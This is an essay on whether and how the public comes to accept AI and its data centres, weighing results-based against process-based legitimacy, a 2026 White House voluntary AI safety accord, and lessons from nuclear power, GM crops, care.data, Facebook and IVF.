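Near their data centres, developers have had to offer results to people who may not be their customers. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* warns that a lack of local support could constrain AI's growth. A week before Nadella spoke at Davos, Microsoft announced a plan called "Community-First AI Infrastructure". It promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, and to replenish more water than it used. It also said it would train local people for jobs, support local non-profits and stop asking towns for cuts in property tax, which pays for schools and hospitals. In March 2026 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and several other companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to cover the cost of the power their data centres need.

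Other arrangements are more specific. Virginia generally requires a company to create at least 50 jobs before exempting its data centre equipment from sales tax. Memphis has set aside a quarter of the property tax from xAI's site for neighbourhoods within five miles.

Permanent jobs are usually the smallest of these benefits. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical large data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 to run it. Tax revenue can be a far larger benefit. In the same report, the commission also estimated that the industry's growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation, which helps explain why companies now make promises about electricity.

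There is little good evidence on whether these offers win people over, because most are recent. Simple comparisons would also mislead, since companies have most reason to be generous where they expect opposition. A few cases are still informative.

In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the industry supplies more than a third of the county's general revenue and helps keep other taxes down. But in March 2025 the county's supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centres in certain zones, so each new proposal now needs a public hearing. The county has kept its existing data centres, so the revenue may have made people willing to tolerate those but not to welcome more.

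In Tucson, Arizona, the developer of a large data centre offered to cool it with reclaimed water and to pay for an 18-mile pipeline. The plan required the city to annex the site, which the council unanimously refused to do in August 2025. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, but the objections led to a better design that needed much less water.

Payments can even reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository. 50.8% said they would accept it, but support fell to 24.6% when the researchers added a yearly payment to each resident. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. The question was hypothetical, and Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, whereas few people feel a duty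 to host a Microsoft data centre. Compensation may therefore work better for data centres than it did there, at least if it arrives on time. At San Cristobal, residents turned against the mine when the jobs they expected were late.

### Using AI and agreeing to it

People can use AI widely without supporting it. They have taken it up in enormous numbers, but voters have rejected data centres in most local ballots on them. Defenders of the view that acceptance is earned by useful results often treat use as the best evidence of what people want. They argue that answering a poll requires no commitment, while people who use a chatbot every day have shown that they value it. This argument has some merit, and a critic who dismisses all use as coerced is not taking users seriously.

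In "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps", Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave while others stayed, which by the usual reasoning shows that they valued it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. Many used TikTok even though they wished it did not exist, because being the only one not using it would have been worse.

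Chatbots are useful even to someone whose peers don't use them, which may not be true of TikTok, so the trap is probably weaker. It could still catch students whose classmates use AI, or translators who must match the prices of competitors who do. Their use shows that they prefer having AI to going without it while others have it, but not that they are glad the industry is building it, let alone that they agree to whatever it builds next.

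A harder problem is that the gains and losses are spread unevenly. A translator in Lisbon may lose her income because clients in London save money. Some economists would call this an improvement if the clients gain more than she loses, because they could compensate her in full and still be better off. But nobody has to compensate her. Defenders can fairly reply that governments exist to redistribute gains and have done so after earlier economic changes. Acceptance then depends on taxes and welfare, which the companies don't control, as well as on useful products.

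Timing also limits this view, because people can judge results only once they have them. That works for an office assistant, which a company can improve or withdraw, and for data centres, because a town disappointed with one can refuse the next. Those who want public agreement before anyone builds superintelligence worry about a system that nobody could withdraw. Defenders of the results view mostly answer that such a system is unlikely, or that companies would stop in time. Huang, for example, told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

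## The view that legitimacy depends on who decides and who can be held to account

Many legal scholars and political theorists argue that people have reason to accept transformative AI only if somebody with proper authority makes the main decisions and somebody can punish a company that breaks the rules. Huang expects companies to stop in time if their AI becomes dangerous. These scholars and theorists object that nobody outside the companies could make them stop, which they consider a problem even if Huang is right.

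Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself". He wants the rules for AI to come from "democratic institutions answerable to the public".

People who hold this view care about process legitimacy but disagree about which part of the process matters most. Some put accountability first: they want outsiders to be able to inspect what a company does and penalise it. Others put participation first and want the people affected to have a say in the decision. Either can exist without the other, since a regulator could fine companies heavily without ever consulting citizens, and a company could consult thousands of citizens and still be free to ignore them.

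### Trustworthiness before trust

The case for accountability draws heavily on Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that an organisation that wants trust should become trustworthy and then give outsiders good evidence that it is. British politicians and business leaders were worried about a supposed crisis of trust and wanted to rebuild trust itself, which she thought was the wrong aim. In a later talk, she used the example of the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They needed evidence about whether he deserved their trust, rather than more trust in him.

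O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", in which independent people who understand the work judge it and report in terms that others can use. She complained that the targets and league tables British governments had set for schools and hospitals pushed professionals to improve their scores rather than serve pupils and patients. She did not think publishing more information would solve the problem, since most people cannot assess it and a dishonest organisation can publish falsehoods. A frontier lab that releases a 200-page safety report meets O'Neill's standard only if somebody qualified, whom the lab does not control, can check the report and say publicly if it is wrong.

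### Institutions that can enforce rules

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, reach a similar conclusion about AI from sociology. They point out that the public is mostly subject to AI rather than a user of it, as when software screens a job application, and that people often don't know it is there. People in this position can't assess the system and usually can't refuse it, so the company won't lose sales if they distrust it. Researchers who study trust in AI often imagine instead a user who studies a system and decides whether to rely on it. Many more people knowingly use AI now than in 2021, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day still can't inspect the model behind it.

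People deal with the same difficulty elsewhere by trusting a system of rules. A patient doesn't check a surgeon's training, because the white coat shows that the surgeon answers to a hospital, a licensing board and the courts. Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, argue that such a system needs symbols people can understand, norms with visible penalties for breaking them, and officials with the power to act. When they wrote, AI had plenty of published principles but few visible penalties and few officials who could impose them.

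Knowles and Richards' remedy is documentation that expert outside auditors can examine, backed by regulators who can weed out harmful systems. Decisions on particular systems would gradually build up into something like case law. Companies could not certify themselves, because the public would then be relying on each company's goodwill. Knowles and Richards also think companies should not try to explain to the public how their models work, since this implies that citizens are responsible for checking the models themselves.

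### Why well-behaved AI could still meet resistance

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accountability would still be necessary if AI systems reliably did what they should, because even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Alignment concerns whether a system safely pursues the right objectives, while legitimacy, in the sociological sense Abiri uses, concerns who had the right to choose those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that authority.

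Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people speak to far larger audiences, but the public came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech, and the companies risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions about posts. Abiri thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to set the rules.

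The example supports Abiri's argument less clearly than Abiri suggests. Critics of social media also blamed it for bullying and disinformation, which are complaints about results, and the largest platforms still have billions of users. It is hard to say how strong the backlash would have been if the platforms had worked well and people had doubted only their authority.

Abiri wants legislatures, regulators or professional bodies to adopt the most important rules for AI, because people already regard such bodies as entitled to make them. The rules would come with reasons in plain language, and anyone affected by a decision could get an impartial review. A public body might also write the "constitution", the set of principles a company such as Anthropic uses to steer its models.

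Following legal form can make policies seem a little more legitimate even where the public has no say. Abiri cites a study in which Chinese respondents considered government policies, including online censorship, more legitimate when they followed legal form, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This suggests a risk that organisations can win some acceptance by adopting legal forms only for show. Abiri uses the term "legitimacy-washing" for published rules that constrain nobody and consultations that give people no real voice.

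### Reasons to involve citizens

Decision-makers can be held to account without asking the public what it wants. In a 1990 article on environmental risk, Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for asking. The normative reason is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not this improves the decisions. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision they helped to make. The substantive reason is that ordinary people sometimes judge risks as well as experts do, or better.

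Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, are a standard example of the substantive reason. In 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium, but the upland soil was peat, from which grass kept absorbing it. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that they had also ignored what farmers told them about how sheep behave on open hillsides.

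It is less clear that citizens have comparable knowledge about transformative AI. Nurses and teachers can describe how a new tool affects a ward or classroom, but nobody has worked alongside a superintelligence. For the gravest risks, the case for involving citizens therefore has to rest mainly on the normative reason, which is that they are entitled to say how much risk they will accept, even if they may not be able to tell engineers how likely a catastrophe is.

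A developer who cares only about the instrumental reason will be tempted to consult people to quiet them. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programmes, described this temptation in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). The article reproduced a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or to correct their attitudes. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may speak but officials still decide. Residents have real power over the result only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

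Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. A higher rung is not always better, because residents with complete control can still make decisions that harm their neighbours.

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues applied the complaint to AI in "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), which warns against "participation-washing". They note that people already contribute to AI without recognition, for example when they label images to prove to a website that they are human. A company can also hold one workshop, call it public involvement and change nothing. Such an exercise is much easier to judge if the company says beforehand which decisions the public could alter and reports afterwards whether any changed.

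### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026 shows how much accountability such a deal can provide. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with the president of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

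Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The text describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, during both training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

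The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

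On paper this resembles what Knowles and Richards asked for, except that nobody has clear power to enforce it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. By comparison, a law California passed in September 2025 gave the state's attorney general power to seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer.

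The Federal Trade Commission might have some leverage. When the Biden administration obtained similar promises in 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the commission could enforce them. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. It charged Facebook over privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order.

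That route now looks uncertain. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the commission has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A broken promise to hire an auditor does not clearly fall into either category, and the commission would have to choose to act against companies that the president has praised for "self-policing".

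Hiring an auditor will not necessarily provide much of a check either. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter standards, but there is good evidence for the worry.

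In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord, each AI company will hire its own auditor, much as the ordinary Gujarat factories did.

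Opinion on the accord divides mostly over whether self-regulation is a reasonable place to start. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". He has proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". O'Neill would presumably add that people need a way to find out whether the companies are safe.

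The accord does even less for participation, since none of its four layers gives citizens a role and the companies will meet among themselves to set standards. The government's own review of frontier AI has also been confidential. Three weeks before the accord was signed, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind that review. A secret review might make AI safer, but the public can't judge whether it does.

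### Whether people trust governments to regulate AI

People who distrust AI companies often distrust governments as well. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 includes an Ipsos survey on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore.

The contrast fits poorly with Knowles and Richards's theory. Singapore has relied largely on voluntary guidelines for AI, so strict enforcement is unlikely to explain why its people are so confident. They may instead trust their government in general. But the survey was about governments rather than AI, so it does not test the theory directly.

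Americans' low trust in government is also a weak argument for leaving companies alone. The AI Index reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. Some of those who distrust the government probably expect it to do too little. O'Neill's argument also applies here, because distrust of a government with few means of checking AI may be well placed, in which case the remedy is a better regulator.

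"Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance" (2019), which reports a series of experiments by Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues, casts doubt on how much a fair process can achieve. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the result mattered far more. Tyler had found nearly the reverse in Chicago. Both findings could be right, since Tyler asked people how police officers and judges had treated them in person, and most citizens have no such encounter with a national policy on AI.

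If so, a fair process will win over fewer opponents of AI than its advocates hope. People who use "legitimacy" in the normative sense can accept this, because they think people are owed a fair process whether or not it changes their minds. But a government that adopts such a process only to reduce opposition may be disappointed.

### Capture and speed

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to this because the companies have much of the expertise and pay far more than a government can. Even an experienced regulator can rely too heavily on a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed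 in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

At the 2026 G7 summit, AI company executives proposed a common framework for setting standards in which they would take on some oversight responsibilities. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends agreeing, provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a general case for this kind of arrangement in the early 1990s. They argued that a public-interest group can expose overly friendly deals between regulators and companies if it takes part in negotiations and has the same information as the regulator. Companies could also capture the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several groups to compete for the role.

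People with no ties to the industry are hard to find. Brookings, which published both of Wheeler's essays, receives unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, although it states that they do not influence its findings. Still, the risk of industry capturing a regulator is a poor reason to prefer self-regulation, since a company that regulates itself already controls its own oversight.

A fair process is also slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The White House accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was signed.

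Defenders can reply that a legislature need not write every detail. It can pass a general duty, let an agency update the technical rules and give that agency emergency powers. Despite its failings over the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration was able to ground the aircraft three days after the second crash because Congress had given it the authority long before. The pace of AI is also part of the disagreement. A public with a real say might choose to slow development, so a company can hardly use its own speed to justify leaving the public out.

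### Small panels and the wider public

A whole country cannot deliberate together, so advocates of participation often propose a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population. The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports public deliberation but objects to letting such panels decide policy. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that deliberation can make a panel's views unrepresentative. Suppose 100 people spend several weekends hearing evidence about superintelligence, and many change their minds. The panel no longer thinks roughly as the population does, because everyone else missed the evidence. The members probably also disagree among themselves, so an outsider cannot know which side she would have joined. If the panel's decision binds her anyway, she must defer to it blindly.

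One reply is that citizens already defer to legislatures and courts. Lafont answers that this deference is not blind, since voters can remove legislators and litigants can appeal, whereas a panel disbands when its work ends. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends giving such panels real power, partly because a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. Elections don't, because candidates usually need money, contacts or fame. That is a good argument that the selection is fair, but it doesn't give the people who weren't selected a way to object to the result.

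Lafont proposes that panels inform public debate rather than settle it. A panel can show voters what people like them came to think after hearing the evidence, or challenge a policy that most people have never examined. Abiri adds that a panel's materials and proceedings should be public, and that the institution it advises should have to adopt its recommendations or justify departing from them.

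Arnstein might well have called this tokenism, because officials still make the decision. Lafont can answer that the power to decide belongs to the whole electorate, which can vote out a government that ignores good advice. But this answer does not apply to a panel that advises a frontier lab, because the public cannot vote out the company's board.

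## What happened to earlier technologies that lost or kept public support

In warning about "social permission", Nadella assumes that the public can stop a technology by turning against it, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence hope that this is true. It has been only partly true of earlier technologies. Public opposition once left a finished power station idle, and it kept a family of crops out of most of Europe. But other technologies spread even though many people distrusted them, and in every case below, opponents failed to stop the technology worldwide.

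### Nuclear power

Austria is the clearest case of voters stopping a technology outright. In 1972 builders began work on a 692-megawatt nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, under a programme that parliament had backed unanimously. In 1976 the government began a campaign to inform people about nuclear power, which set off a public argument and then large demonstrations. By 1978 the plant was ready to start and had every permit it needed. According to the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument for opening it was that the country could not waste the money already spent.

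Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to open but failed to win enough opposition support in parliament, so he called a referendum. On 5 November 1978 Austrians rejected nuclear power by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Later governments considered reviving the plant but abandoned the idea after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Zwentendorf cost a total of about €1 billion and never produced nuclear power.

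The result partly reflected voters' views of Kreisky. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history, says the main opposition party turned against the plant "overnight" once he called the referendum. Its members became especially active when Kreisky hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost. If about 15,000 people had voted the other way, the reactor would have opened. Opponents also had two advantages that had little to do with public opinion. The government had put the decision to a vote, and Austria could manage without the plant because it had plenty of hydropower and could burn coal.

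Orders for new nuclear reactors in the United States had collapsed before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the date from which people often trace the decline of nuclear power there. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported soon after the accident. Koomey and Nate Hultman found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

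Koomey and Hultman mostly blame economics. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to around 3% after the 1973 oil shock. By 1975 utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, well above their usual target of 15 to 20%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for plants that took a decade to build. Companies had also started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

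Cost and opinion are hard to separate, though, because objectors can make a plant more expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, which it calls suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs. A utility that abandons a reactor after years of hearings and redesign will probably give a true financial reason, even if opposition helped raise the cost. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules introduced after Three Mile Island added to costs, but think that some of the rules were justified and that the other pressures together mattered more. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output if it reopened.

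Chernobyl seems to have had a larger effect. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries that had built reactors. After 1986 the yearly growth in working reactors fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 per country in democracies, and by 0.3 or less elsewhere. In Sweden, the Green Party won more votes in areas with more radioactive fallout, even after allowing for earlier local attitudes to nuclear power (Mehic, 2023, *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*). In November 1987 Italians voted by large majorities to repeal three laws that helped the industry, including one that let a government committee choose sites when regions failed to. Italy shut its last reactors in 1990.

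The timing in the 34-country study probably exaggerates Chernobyl's effect. By 1979 an American reactor took about 12 years to build, so those due to open in the late 1980s were ordered in the mid-1970s, and utilities had cancelled most of them before the 1986 accident. Growth in American nuclear power would have stopped around then even without Chernobyl.

Makarin and colleagues also show that nuclear power's competitors, as well as public fear, contributed to its slowdown. After Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel companies gave more to members of Congress, and the members who received their money voted against nuclear power more often than before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it, though they were no more likely to raise other public safety issues. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear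 Energy Investment*, adds that the slowdown in democracies was greater in countries with large fossil-fuel reserves. Those countries had richer lobbies, but they also had an alternative to nuclear power. France, with little coal or gas of its own, went on to get most of its electricity from reactors.

Authoritarian governments could ignore opposition for longer. Ferdinand Marcos built the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines while suppressing dissent. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* recounts that when his dictatorship fell in 1986, people associated the plant with the regime's corruption, and the new government mothballed it within months. Chernobyl happened in the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much the plant's association with Marcos influenced the decision.

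Stopping reactors also did harm. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel and people breathed dirtier air. They warn against taking the figure literally and could not put a value on the accidents avoided. But they also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement and that those reactors had more accidents, so people who voted for safety may have ended up less safe.

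### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2019 farmers worldwide were growing them on about 190 million hectares, mostly in the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada, and more than 90% of American maize and soya was GM. The crops hardly spread in Europe. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals. Approvals depended on member states' votes, so this was enough to stall the system, and the European Union approved no new GM crop between late 1998 and May 2004. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so.

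European shoppers also had unusual power. British supermarkets had sold a labelled GM tomato paste fairly well from 1996, but as the controversy grew they withdrew it and removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Switching cost them little because non-GM tomatoes and soya were easy to buy and shoppers could not taste the difference. GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, so shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing them.

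Britain then held a government-funded debate, GM Nation?, to find out what its public thought. It ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003 under an independent board. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, reports that nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each were held beforehand to explore how the public saw the subject. About 1,000 people then went to six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations held about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. Some 20,000 people took part in all, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. As a check on the open meetings, the organisers also recruited 77 people to reflect the population. These recruits met in small groups twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM in between.

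The campaign group GMWatch (2003) reported that on 54% of the forms, people said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. According to the official report, there was little support for growing them soon, and people's attitudes hardened as they learned more.

Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, but people who care about GM crops are more likely to do so. The evaluators therefore commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to represent the country, immediately after the debate. In that survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the two sets of answers in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* and concluded that the debate's respondents did not fully represent the public, much of which was ambivalent. A House of Commons committee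 was harsher in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), calling the exercise "an opportunity missed" that had reached mainly people who already held views. It blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The scientific and economic reviews meant to inform the debate came out too late to be much use.

The evaluators were right about the sample, but their survey was hardly good news for the industry. In the same firm's surveys, 56% had been opposed in February 2003, so opposition had apparently fallen by 20 points in about six months, but support had not risen. People had moved to "neither" or "don't know", and 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health. An open debate can exaggerate public anger, but people may still not want a product even if they aren't angry about it.

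Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy, and it is doubtful that it changed anything. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later because the conditions made it uneconomic. As with American reactors, the company gave up even though the government had not refused permission.

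Pew Research Center surveys in the late 2010s found that about half of American adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Pew’s disappointing use of invalid survey methods on GM food risk perceptions* argues that such questions create the worry they measure, because most people have never thought about the subject. That may well be right, but Americans who did worry had few opportunities to act on it. Federal law did not require labels until 2022, and much of the crop went into animal feed, oils and sweeteners.

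European farmers import millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed their animals. The law does not require meat from these animals to be labelled, so it is hard for shoppers to know when GM crops were used to produce it. Opposition has been far more effective against GM crops that people could see growing in fields or listed on food packets.

### England's care.data scheme

In February 2014 the health service suspended care.data, a scheme to collect family doctors' records. The scheme had more legal authority than most technologies get, because doctors' contracts obliged them to hand over the records monthly unless a patient opted out. Carter and colleagues give three reasons why this was not enough. First, the scheme lacked the signs people use to judge whether something is safe. Its leaflet could pass for junk mail, included no opt-out form, and explained the benefits of sharing data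 but not the risks. Second, the scheme changed what patients could expect of their own doctor, who was supposed to keep their information confidential. Third, people could not tell whether it served the public good, since its stated aims included economic growth as well as better care.

The suspension was meant to last six months but went on for more than two years, and no family doctor's records were ever uploaded. About 700,000 people asked for their information not to be passed on, but the health service disregarded those requests until April 2016, according to The Conversation. In July 2016 ministers published a review of data security and consent by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian. The ministerial statement, the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, announced the closure of care.data the same day and said that the government remained "absolutely committed"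 to sharing data.

Patients could refuse individually, an option few people have with a power station, and enough refusals would have left gaps in the data. Their doctors, who held the records, also objected. The health service could keep running without the new database, so ministers lost little by waiting.

The dispute has since resumed twice. ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out* reports that the health service postponed a successor scheme in 2021 after more than a million people opted out. The second dispute concerns the health service's £330 million contract with a group led by the American data company Palantir for a platform linking hospital information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, reports that opt-outs from data sharing rose by roughly 60,000 in four months. *Palantir NHS data platform*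 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed formal objections to the platform by the end of September. EveryDoctor, which campaigns against the contract, reports in *Palantir and the NHS* that ministers extended it by two years in November 2026, rather than letting it end in March 2027, while they look for a supplier through a new tender. They said that patients' care depended on continuity. One possible reason the contract survived is that hospitals were already using the platform, whereas care.data was still a plan when people objected to it.

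### Social media and IVF

Social media companies have never needed that kind of permission. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom knew nothing about it. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* cites this, along with care.data, as a scandal that damaged public acceptance, and notes that it led to calls for stricter regulation. Yet Facebook's monthly users rose from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.32 billion a year later.

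Facebook could start operating without a new law, and it reached its users directly rather than through businesses such as supermarkets. People could delete the app, but they would lose touch with friends who kept it, and no rival had the same friends on it. Governments have since gained some leverage. In December 2025, Australia began requiring the large platforms to keep out children under 16. Social media was about 20 years old by then, and the law restricts who may use it without threatening its existence.

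In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, met fierce opposition at first but later won people over. *Robert Edwards*, a study of the scientist who developed IVF with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, describes "almost visceral reactions" against it in Britain's medical and scientific establishment. The establishment began to engage seriously with IVF only after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. When doctors tried to open a clinic in Virginia, a public hearing became a shouting match, according to *Use of in vitro fertilization*.

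The wider public may have been less frightened than the establishment. In a Gallup poll taken weeks after Louise Brown's birth, 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* shows that the British press treated the story as one couple's happiness rather than as a scientific advance. Acceptance still depended on a healthy baby. *A Baby Named Louise* reports that doctors carried out more than 60 tests on Brown in her first days to convince sceptics, and that she has wondered what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability.

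In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban research on human embryos, on which further progress in IVF depended. The bill's opponents kept it from reaching a final vote, and in 1990 Parliament instead passed a law that set up a licensing authority and limited research to an embryo's first 14 days. More than 12 million IVF babies have now been born. A survey of over 6,000 people in six European countries, *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, found favourable attitudes to the treatment and to public funding for it.

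People who think results earn public acceptance can fairly cite IVF as their best example. But its results came quickly and anyone could judge them, and the couples who took most of the risk had asked for the treatment. People who put more weight on process can point to the 1990 law, but public support came first, so the law may have done more to keep that support than to create it.

### When opposition works

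The number of people who oppose a technology is a poor predictor of whether it goes ahead. A bare majority stopped the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and GM crops stayed out of Britain even though only 36% of people opposed GM food. Opposition has worked when it reached people who could refuse the technology, such as referendum voters, ministers in Brussels, supermarket buyers or family doctors. Facebook had many critics, but there was no one in a similar position for them to persuade.

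Those with the power to refuse a technology also need an alternative to it. Austria had hydropower instead of nuclear power, supermarkets had non-GM soya, and the health service had its existing records. Having a substitute may matter more than how strongly people object. The lack of one would explain why France kept its reactors, although its centralised state also gave local objectors few chances to intervene.

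Timing matters for a similar reason. The two English data schemes suggest that something is easier to stop before people depend on it. This is only a tendency, since Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 after using nuclear power for about six decades.

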